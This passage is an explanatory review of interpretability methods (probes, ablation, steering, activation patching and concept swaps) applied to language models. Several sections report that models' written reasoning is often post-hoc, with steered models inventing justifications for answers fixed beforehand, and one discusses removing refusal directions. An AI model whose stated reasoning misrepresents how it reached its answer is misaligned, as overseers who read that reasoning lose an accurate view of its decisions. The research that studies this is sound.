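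The last layer has to encode the next token, so the gap might have existed only there. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the test at lower layers. At layer 16 of 32, neither probe was very accurate. From layer 20 upwards, accuracy for the next name was above 0.9, while accuracy for the final answer stayed near 0.2.

The final-answer probe might also have been too weak to detect an existing signal. To check, the researchers added the right candidate's vector to the activations and retrained the probe. Its accuracy was 0.975 with the full vector and 0.317 with a tenth of it, compared with 0.221 when nothing was added. So the probe could detect an answer signal of this form. The model might still have encoded its answer in another form, and Han and colleagues do not claim that the information was absent.

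The pattern reversed when Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with its reasoning mode on. This time the probe could combine activations from all the text so far. The researchers used every position in the reasoning where the next option letter the model would mention differed from its final answer. Over 467 questions, the probe's accuracy at layer 22 exceeded the baseline by 0.628 for the final answer and by 0.230 for the next letter.

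The final-answer probe beat its baseline by 0.402 even before the model had mentioned any option, so it wasn't just repeating a letter from the text. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8 percent of the time and the correct one 11.5 percent, so it was tracking the model's choice rather than the correct answer. The difference between the two targets may come partly from the final answer staying the same throughout an attempt while the next letter keeps changing. The two settings also differed in model, task, positions and probe. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors, but their next-name probes didn't train reliably on DecisionDepth under the new method, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

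They also tried to test whether the signals had any causal effect, but report that their interventions failed validation. They first checked whether steering could change the answer at the point where the model writes it. Steering changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from it.

In a later, exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the whole state before one name with the whole state before another. The model then wrote the other name in 70 percent of cases, compared with 8.6 percent when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of cases. They point out that the first result is close to expected, because the whole state before a name has to encode that name. They also had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as no effect, so the second result doesn't establish that the final answer is independent of the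 replaced state.

### Early answers in written reasoning

If a model settles on its answer early, much of the reasoning that follows may be a consequence of that answer. Settling early can mean that a probe could already predict the answer, that the model would give that answer if interrupted, or that the answer would stay the same whatever the model writes next.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from part of their reasoning. They trained probes that pool activations over the text so far, interrupted the model to ask for its answer, and had another language model predict the answer from the text. On MMLU, which has easier questions, the probes and interruptions predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the model reading the text could.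 In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90 percent throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

The interruptions give this finding more support than the probes alone would, because the model itself produces the answer. On easy questions, it often reaches the same conclusion without the rest of its reasoning. But Boppana and colleagues did not steer the answer, so they did not test whether the state their probes read produces it. The probe's confidence could also change. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90 percent confidence in an answer that was right for Python 2, then switched when the model's reasoning identified the version in question as Python 3.

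Han and colleagues note that their results are compatible with these, partly because models rarely write the answer letter before the conclusion on such questions. A probe might detect an early answer on those questions and still detect the next name in a puzzle.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, interrupted three open reasoning models after every sentence of their reasoning and recorded how confident each was in the answer it then gave. They placed the "commitment boundary" at the sentence that produced the largest rise in confidence, and they call the steps after it epiphenomenal. If the confidences after successive sentences were 0.32, 0.35, 0.90 and 0.91, the boundary would be the third sentence. Across four sets of problems, the boundary came after 13 to 23 percent of the reasoning in a Gemma model and after 43 to 68 percent in gpt-oss-20b.

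To test this, they changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer in 95 percent of runs. When they cut the text off at the boundary and changed 20 percent of the numbers before it, the model kept its answer in 61 percent. The comparison is uneven, because the first version left the whole earlier calculation intact and available to the model. The later text also had some effect, since changing half the numbers in it altered the answer in 28 percent of runs.

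Interruption measures the answer a model would give if forced to stop, and Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that asking for an answer pushes the model to commit to one. That answer may also be unstable. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), models wrote out calculations that involved carrying digits. Their preferred answers changed substantially as they wrote and usually became stably correct only near the end.

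In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether five small models' answers to yes-or-no tasks could be predicted before the models wrote any reasoning. They built a probe from the difference between the average activations for eventual "yes" and "no" answers, taken at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". The probe's AUROC was at least 0.988 in every model for spotting anachronisms, but ranged from 0.688 to 0.878 for logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy most. The word after the colon is not the answer, so the models' preparation of the next word is unlikely to explain the high scores.

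Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20 percent of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models could usually reach their answers without the written reasoning. But when Cox and colleagues inserted reasoning that supported the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronism task, even though probes could predict those answers almost perfectly before the reasoning.

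Cox and colleagues then steered along the probe's direction as the models wrote. This flipped answers more often than steering by the same amount along random perpendicular directions. Sometimes the reasoning changed to fit the new answer, as when a model asserted that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct, but the model drew a conclusion that didn't follow from it.

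These experiments show that the direction affects the answer, but not that it represents a decision made at the colon. The steering continued through every token of the reply, including the answer, so it may have directly favoured the word "yes" or "no". Cox and colleagues suggest stopping the steering before the answer to separate this direct effect from any effect on an earlier decision. They also think the direction represents general concepts such as "implausible" rather than the answer itself. If so, it may be a cause of the decision. In the one reasoning model they tested, probes had some success but steering rarely changed the answer.

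Two other studies combine early decoding with steering. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. Steering reversed the choice in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* found a direction at the end of each answer option that tracks whether the model treats the option as correct. Steering along it made models invent reasoning for the option the researchers chose. After-the-fact reasoning was less common on questions that needed step-by-step mathematics.

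Mendi and Bent found that Qwen3-8B's decision about whether to speak became clearly readable only late in its reasoning. Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a classifier that saw only the text of the conversation. The probe's AUROC was still about the same three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end. When they trained the same model to choose without reasoning, its choice was readable from the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997.

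The rise to 0.976 doesn't by itself show when the model decided, since the model may have just written its conclusion and the probe may be detecting that. A separate test gives some evidence that the reasoning mattered before then. Mendi and Bent kept the first half of the reasoning and compared the model's choices with those it made after neutral filler text. The first half moved the choices modestly but reliably towards those the model made with its full reasoning, even though probes at the halfway point could barely predict the choice.

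## What does removing a feature show, and what does it miss?

Probes can find signs of a decision early in a model's reasoning. To check whether the model uses the feature a probe detects, a researcher can run a necessity test, which means removing the feature and seeing whether the behaviour remains. If the behaviour disappears, the model may have needed the feature; if it remains, the feature may be a by-product. Either conclusion can be wrong, depending on how the researcher removes the feature and how the rest of the network responds.

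### What replaces a removed feature

A network can't run with a gap in its activations, so ablation always means replacing one value with another. For a feature along a unit direction v, the edit is

h′ = h − (h·v)v + cv

where h is the original activation and c is the feature's new value. Setting c to 0 gives the projection from the first section, h − (h·v)v. Researchers can also set c to an average or to the feature's value on another input. They use the same replacements for whole components, such as a neuron or a layer's attention module.

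Suppose the residual stream is (5, 0) and v is (0.6, 0.8), so the feature's value is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Its average over a reference set of inputs is 2, and its value on a randomly chosen input x′ is −1.

| Ablation | A component's output a(x) becomes | The feature's value becomes | Stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | (3.2, −2.4) |
| Mean | The average of a over the reference set | 2 | (4.4, −0.8) |
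| Resample | a(x′) | −1 | (2.6, −3.2) |

The choice of ablation method can determine the result. If the model refuses whenever this feature is above 1, zero and resample ablation stop the refusal, but mean ablation doesn't. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) therefore treats the three methods as different doses of one intervention.

Zero is an arbitrary replacement for most components' outputs. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out that later parts of a network may rely on a component's average output as a constant, and they found the results of zero ablation noisy. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, picks the last name in a sentence. For example, if Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone a drink, the model should name Mary. For mean ablation, they replaced a component's output with its average over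 sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name should come next but kept the information that a name was due.

Removing a direction at one layer doesn't keep it out of later layers. In the example, projecting out v leaves the stream at (3.2, −2.4). If the next layer adds the update (1, 2), the feature's value rises from 0 to 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2. The layer can compute this update from the rest of the stream or from other positions, which the edit didn't change. Researchers therefore often project the direction out after every layer, but a positive result then doesn't show at which layer the model needed the feature.

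### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used removal to follow up on probing. They set out to test whether BERT uses grammatical properties that probes can recover, such as a word's part of speech. BERT is a language model from Google that learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides.

A property can be predicted from many directions in the activations, so removing one direction rarely removes the property. Elazar and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the property, projected out the directions it used, and trained a new classifier on what remained. They repeated this until a new classifier did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how often it chose the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random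 directions.

The table gives their results for the last layer when BERT could see the word it had to predict. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5 | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
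| Part of speech, coarse categories | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes recovered phrase boundaries well, yet removing the boundary information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal (a rank correlation of about 0.09), but six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

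The random control matters most in the first row. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations and lowered accuracy by 87 percentage points. Removing 738 random directions lowered it by almost 82, so only about 5 points of the fall are specific to the directions the classifiers found.

Results also varied with the task. When BERT was predicting a hidden word, removing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3 percent. Removing information about coarse parts of speech also cut accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82 to 17 percent, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34 percent. For example, BERT predicted "rotate" where it had previously predicted "and", and "final" where it had predicted "a".

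Elazar and colleagues also saw later layers restore a property erased from an earlier one. They left the word visible, erased coarse part of speech at one of the first seven layers, and trained new probes on the layers after it. These probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. When they erased the property at a later layer, accuracy fell by 17 to 46 points, perhaps because fewer layers remained to rebuild it. When the word was hidden, the later layers recovered less after an early removal than after a late one.

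### Was the property really gone?

If removing a feature doesn't change a model's behavior, the removal may have left the property in place, and if behavior does change, the removal may have affected other properties too. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) call full removal of the target property completeness and preservation of other properties selectivity. They tested interventions for both on sentences like "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The interventions targeted whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and were supposed to preserve the same information about the nearby noun ("keys").

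They measured both with validation probes, which they trained on separate sentences and did not use for the edit. After a perfect removal, a validation probe for a property with k possible values should give each of them the same probability. The completeness score is

completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × δ

where δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probe's probabilities and equal ones. Suppose the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 80 percent after the edit. Then δ is 0.3, and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. Selectivity similarly starts at 1 and falls as the edit changes the probe's prediction for the other noun. Canby and colleagues combine the two as

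reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

so an edit that does nothing scores zero despite being perfectly selective.

At BERT's last layer, the repeated projection used in amnesic probing scored 0.33 for completeness, 0.78 for selectivity and 0.46 for reliability. A related removal method had a similar reliability, 0.43. A third method used the same classifiers as repeated projection but pushed the activation towards the opposite value, from singular to plural or the reverse. It scored 1.00 for completeness, 0.72 for selectivity and 0.83 for reliability. No method was reliable at every layer.

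The low completeness scores may partly reflect the test. Every subject in an English sentence is either singular or plural, so the validation probes had not been trained on activations like the ones that removing number produces. Canby and colleagues suggest that this explains much of the gap. On that view, replacing a property with a different value is a better-defined experiment than erasing it. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since used the same three scores to compare methods on a much larger model, Llama-3-8B.

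### A removal that worked

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave 100 requests to Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Each request conflicted mildly with the values developers train into models. One was for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. A panel of language models classified the replies. In 42 cases, Llama replied with a clarifying question instead of an answer.

A probe on the state just before the reply separated these cases from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where guessing would give 0.5. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on the activations of a much smaller Llama model, which hadn't written any of the replies. So part of the probe's success came from the prompts, probably because some were more ambiguous than others.

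Jalal-Kamali used half the requests to find a direction, taking the average activation at layer 40 for clarifying questions and subtracting the average for the other replies. Llama then generated replies to the remaining 50 requests with this direction projected out at all 80 layers. Jalal-Kamali then swapped the two halves and repeated the experiment.

| Requests tested | Clarifying questions with no ablation | With the direction removed | With a random direction removed |
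|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Other 50 | 23 | 5 | 23 |

The statistical test, McNemar's, counts only the requests whose outcome changed. In the first split, 14 replies stopped being clarifying questions and 2 became clarifying questions. If the ablation made no difference, changes either way would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 times in 1,000. In the second split, all 18 changes went the same way, which would happen by chance about 8 times in a million. The directions from the two halves were also similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 would mean identical).

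The random control shows that not every edit of this form suppresses clarifying questions. It still changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 replies. But it probably removed much less activity than the main edit, because the stream has 8,192 dimensions and its component along a random direction is typically only about 1 percent of its length. A stricter control would remove a component as large as the one the main edit removed, such as one along a direction that tracks an unrelated property of the prompts.

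Steering supports the same conclusion. The share of clarifying questions was 0 percent at the strongest negative setting and 86 percent at the strongest positive one. Together, the experiments make it very unlikely that the direction is a by-product, but they don't show that it is the decision itself. The ablation applied at every layer while Llama generated its reply, so it would also have removed a later state that only carries out the decision. Llama also didn't need the direction in every case, since 9 and 5 clarifying questions remained after the ablation.

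### When the behaviour has another sufficient cause

When Tiwari and colleagues removed the features closest to their truth probe, most of the model's answers stayed the same. Removing a by-product would have this result, but removing a feature that helps cause the behaviour can too.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from philosophy to explain one reason that removing a feature can miss a cause. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would be enough to break it, which philosophers call overdetermination. The bottle still breaks if you remove either rock, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither had any effect.

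Suppose two features in a language model each add 6 to a score that is otherwise −3, and a squashing function turns the score into a probability of refusal.

| Features present | Score | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 9 | More than 99.9% |
| Either one alone | 3 | 95% |
| Neither | −3 | 5% |

Removing either feature alone hardly changes the behaviour, while removing both nearly eliminates it. Joint ablation can reveal this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty candidate features have 190 pairs and more than a million subsets. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time. Measuring the score as well as the answer also helps, because the drop from 9 to 3 is easy to see. Researchers can also turn a feature on where it is normally off, since a redundant cause can still produce the behaviour by itself.

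Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of several components usually add up, so each has a measurable share. Neuroscience does have a clear case of redundancy, which Hu and colleagues describe in a brain area that mice use to plan movements. When researchers briefly silenced the area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the planned pattern. When they silenced it in both hemispheres, the pattern did not recover before the mouse had to move.

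### When later components compensate

A network can also respond to an ablation in ways that hide its effect. Each attention module has several heads that work in parallel. Wang and colleagues identified three "name mover" heads that copy the right name, Mary in the example, to the end of the sentence. When they removed all three, the gap between the logits of the two names shrank by only 5 percent, because other heads, which they call backup name movers, took over the copying.

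Mueller compares this to a case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. Stopping only Billy's throw would not have saved the bottle, and removing only the backup heads would likewise have made them look unimportant. Researchers therefore have to remove the main heads first to find the backup heads.

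To measure such compensation, researchers compare two effects. The direct effect of removing a component is the change in a logit when all later components keep their original outputs. The total effect is the change when the later components respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

self-repair = total effect − direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

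Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found strong compensation in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. In *The Hydra Effect*, they removed one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed a middle layer, later components restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a straight-line fit to the removed layer's direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in compensation.

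Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from several families of models running on ordinary text. For many heads in the later layers, downstream components partly compensated for the loss on average. The amount of compensation varied widely between tokens, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. Researchers therefore have no standard correction to apply to an ablation result.

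Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup component. Before computing the logits, the network divides the final stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. By a rough estimate, this alone offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect.

Another part of the compensation comes from later components that normally oppose earlier ones. Suppose one component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that compensation in general works this way, by removing opposition that was already present in the intact model.

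In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found opposition of this kind in five of seven families of open models, where a layer's update tended to point partly against the update from the layer just before it. The opposition grew when they scaled up the earlier update. When they removed that update entirely, the next layer often wrote some of the same content back, most strongly in early layers. They caution that an edit this extreme puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use.

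If a backup head takes over when a head is removed, the small total effect understates the removed head's role, because that head performed the function in the normal run. The small total effect is accurate if a later component was cancelling most of the removed component's output. In that case, the direct effect overstates the removed component's contribution.

Researchers can distinguish backup heads from opposing components by comparing each later component's output before and after the ablation. A backup head contributes little until the main head is removed, whereas an opposing component already counteracts the main head in the intact model. Researchers can also prevent compensation by holding later components at their original outputs, but a feature that affects the behaviour only through those components will then seem to have no effect.

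### When effects don't pass down the chain

Removing a feature can leave the behaviour unchanged even if that feature strongly affects a second feature, which strongly affects the behaviour. This is possible because causal dependence is not always transitive. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who ducks to avoid a rolling boulder and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder, so survival doesn't depend on it.

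The same thing can happen with three units. Let b copy a, and let the output y be 0 only if a is 1 and b is 0. When a is 1, b and y are both 1. Setting b to 0 changes y to 0. Setting a to 0 also changes b to 0, but y stays at 1. A necessity test that measured only the output would find b but miss a, even though a determines b.

Mueller cites two conditions that are together sufficient for dependence to pass from one feature through a second to the output: the first feature can produce every value of the second, and every path from the first feature to the output runs through the second. Single neurons and SAE units will rarely meet these conditions, because many other units also affect the second feature and many paths bypass it. So even if experiments show that a decision activates a feature and that the feature affects the behaviour, a separate test is needed to show whether the decision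 affects the behaviour.

Measuring effects on intermediate features as well as on the output can reveal early features that an analysis of the output alone would miss. For example, one feature helps the small model Pythia-70M continue numbered lists. An earlier analysis found it by its effect on the output but couldn't show where it came from. Mueller then measured effects on the feature itself and found that units for particular numbers fed units for lists of numbers, which fed units for increasing sequences.

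### When the behaviour disappears for the wrong reason

An ablation can also stop a behaviour that never depended on the feature, sometimes because it causes general damage. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once by upsetting circuits downstream, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song.

Matched controls detect damage that any edit of the same size would cause, as with the grammatical relations in BERT. They don't detect damage specific to the chosen direction, so researchers also check the model's output on other tasks. *From Latents to Wires* (2026) accepts a candidate refusal direction only if removing it barely changes the next-token probabilities on comparable writing requests that the model doesn't refuse. The limit is a KL divergence of 0.1, where 0 means identical probabilities.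 This check can miss a reply that becomes incoherent later, so someone also has to read or grade whole replies to make sure the model hasn't stopped refusing only because it writes nonsense.

Another cause is that ablation can produce activations that no input would produce. Zero ablation carries the most obvious risk, but averages can be unnatural too. If the values of two neurons always lie on a circle, their average is the centre, which they never reach. Rushing and Nanda found that zero-ablating one head sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had supported that token. Because the head was in the last layer, no other component could respond, so the rise came entirely from the rescaling of the stream. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the scaling factor fixed. Resample ablation uses values that do occur, but each replacement brings in information from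 another input. McGrath and colleagues saw large differences between replacements and averaged over 15 per prompt.

The third cause is the loss of correlated information. A classifier trained to find parts of speech may partly rely on a word's position in the sentence, so projecting out the classifier's directions also removes some information about position. To test this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT's word-prediction layer the correct labels for the removed property and retrained it. With coarse parts of speech, accuracy rose from 61.9 to 97.3 percent, so the missing labels were enough to explain the damage. With grammatical relations, it reached only 73.8 percent, which suggests that the removal had taken other information as well. However, retraining changes the layer, so even a full recovery shows only that the labels can make up for the loss, and BERT may not have been using the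 property originally.

Refusal is correlated with danger, so a direction that separates refused prompts from answered ones may also separate dangerous topics from safe ones. Removing it could then stop refusals because the model loses the information that a prompt is dangerous. A researcher can reduce this risk by fitting the direction on equally dangerous prompts, some refused and some answered. They can also train a separate probe for danger and test whether it still works after the ablation. If it does, the loss of that information is a less likely explanation, though the later layers may have relied on a form of it that the probe doesn't detect.

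## What does adding or swapping in a feature show, and what does it miss?

An ablation can miss a cause that has a backup. A sufficiency test instead adds the feature where it is normally absent. If the behaviour then appears, the feature can produce it. The test's main weakness is that the added feature can do so by a route that the unedited model never uses.

### Steering

Steering changes an activation h to h + αv. If v has length 1, this raises the feature's value, h·v, by exactly α, because (h + αv)·v = h·v + α. The researcher chooses the direction, strength, layers and token positions.

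The result of steering can depend on how much a researcher adds to the feature. Suppose a feature stays between 0 and 3 in ordinary runs, and a later neuron subtracts 8 from the feature's value and sets negative results to zero. The neuron then outputs 0 on every ordinary input. If a researcher adds 10 to a feature value of 1, the neuron outputs 11 − 8 = 3. If the neuron raises the logit of "Sorry", the model may then refuse. The steering caused that refusal, but the feature never causes refusals this way in unedited runs.

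Steering along random directions of the same length doesn't guard against an unnatural route, because a random direction would barely change the feature. The researcher can detect such a route by trying several strengths, including some that keep the feature within its ordinary range. An effect that grows steadily within that range is better evidence than one that appears only far beyond it.

### Patching in two directions

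Activation patching uses values from real runs, so researchers don't have to choose a strength. It needs two similar prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which a model should complete with "Rome" and "Paris" respectively. If the behaviour of interest is answering "Rome", the first prompt gives the clean run and the second gives the corrupted run.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that the direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run (noising) tests whether the model needs the original activation to keep the behaviour. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour.

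These tests can give different results. Suppose two components, A and B, are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. The table shows the output under three possible wirings when a researcher patches only A.

| Run | A | B | Output is A AND B | Output is A OR B | Output is B (A is an unused copy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with A corrupted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
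| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A restored | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With an AND gate, corrupting A changes the output but restoring A doesn't, so only the necessity test detects A. With an OR gate, only the sufficiency test detects A. Neither test detects the unused copy. Heimersheim and Nanda note that both gates have counterparts in real transformers. An attention head that depends on an earlier head behaves like part of an AND gate, and a head with a backup behaves like part of an OR gate.

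Failing both tests doesn't prove that a component is a by-product. Suppose the output is 1 whenever at least two of three components are 1, and all three are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Corrupting one component in the clean run leaves the output at 1 because the other two are still 1, and restoring one in the corrupted run leaves it at 0 because the other two are still 0. Each component helps determine the output, but a researcher would have to patch two at a time to see its effect.

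The pair of prompts also limits what patching can find. The Colosseum and Louvre prompts differ in the landmark, so patching can locate the parts of the model that process the landmark, but not the parts that make the answer a city, because those do the same thing in both runs. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate the parts that track the language.

A patch that damages the model can also look like it restores the answer. In the corrupted run, "Paris" has a much higher logit than "Rome", so the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" might be −6. A patch that simply disrupts the model could bring both logits close to zero, raising the difference to about 0 without restoring any information about Rome. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to other measures, but for this reason they recommend also checking each answer separately. Probabilities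 can make two equally strong components appear to differ greatly, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Even a clear positive result in the sufficiency test doesn't show that the patched components are necessary or that they are the only sufficient set, so *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* recommends patching in both directions.

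### Predicting the result of a swap

An interchange intervention tests a hypothesis about what information a patched state holds, which a successful patch alone doesn't show. The researcher writes a simple algorithm that the network might implement, picks one of its variables, and guesses which part of the network stores it. They then copy in that part's state from a run on another input and check whether the output changes as it would if the hypothesis were right.

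In the matching task from earlier, the input (1, 1, 0, 1) gives B₁ = 1, because the first two inputs are equal, and B₂ = 0, because the last two differ. The output is 0 because B₁ and B₂ have different values. Suppose a researcher copies the state that supposedly holds B₁ into this run from a run on (0, 1, 0, 0), where B₁ = 0. If the network follows the algorithm, the output should change to 1. If the copy comes from a run on (0, 0, 1, 1), where B₁ = 1, the output should stay at 0. Testing cases where the output should stay the same matters because an edit that merely disrupts the network would often change it.

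*Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the outputs match for 90 of 100 swaps, the accuracy is 90 percent. With only two possible outputs, guessing would give about 50 percent.

A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers often train a map that rearranges the activations before the swap. In the procedure described in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025), they apply the map, replace some of the resulting coordinates with their values from the other run, and apply the map in reverse. They train the map until the swaps give the predicted outputs. This makes hidden variables easier to find, but it also rewards any map whose swaps give those outputs.

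### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

In July 2026, Anthropic published clear positive results from swaps in its Claude models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a method called the Jacobian lens, which assigns a direction at each layer to every token in the model's vocabulary. The researchers computed these directions by measuring how small changes in the residual stream affect the model's chance of producing each token, immediately or later in the text, and averaging over 1,000 prompts.

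One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then exchanged the activation's coordinates for "spider" and "ant". The edit is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where V holds the two directions, c holds the activation's coordinates along them, and σ exchanges those coordinates. If the stream has 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the edited stream has 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and everything perpendicular to the two directions stays the same. After the swap, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

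The researchers repeated this on 50 questions that require an unspoken intermediate step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's top answer in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The direction for "ant" might contain a little of the direction for "6", so the swap might just insert the answer. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each edit worked. At the median, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer. This is hard to explain if both edits act through the same answer signal, and it fits a model that first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

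A single edit also changed several answers appropriately. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the edit's strength. They failed most often on questions where the original concept had been only weakly active. For those questions, the model may use the information in a form that the lens doesn't capture.

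The researchers also tested which part of a concept's representation affects the model's answers. For each unspoken concept, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They then split the resulting direction into a combination of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the direction's variance, but swapping it alone produced the predicted answer in 61 percent of 90 prompts, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, its success rate fell to 6 percent. Most of the activity that identified the concept therefore had almost no effect on the answer except through the lens directions.

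### What the ablations removed and what they left intact

To test which tasks depend on these directions, the same researchers removed the ten most active ones at every token position over a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was likely to output next, so that the ablation would not directly block the answer. Under the heaviest ablation, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero. Sonnet 4.5's summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller, unedited Haiku 4.5.

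The ablation left many other abilities about as good as before, including writing fluently, classifying sentiment, extracting answers from passages and answering multiple-choice questions. Performance on mathematics problems fell between these extremes. The ablation did much less harm when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps replaced the ones it would otherwise have kept in its activations.

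Another experiment shows one feature causing some behaviours and being a by-product of others. The researchers gave the model eight passages and swapped the direction for each passage's language with the direction for another language. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said the Spanish passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

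The "Spanish" direction was active about equally often in all these tasks, so observation alone would have suggested that it played the same role in each. The model must have used information about the language to continue in Spanish, but it didn't get that information from this direction.

### Directions that promote words

In another test, the researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped in "Rugby", the model said "Rugby". Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), points out that the swap would have changed nothing if the lens were showing only a record of the model's processing, like a scoreboard that records a game without affecting it.

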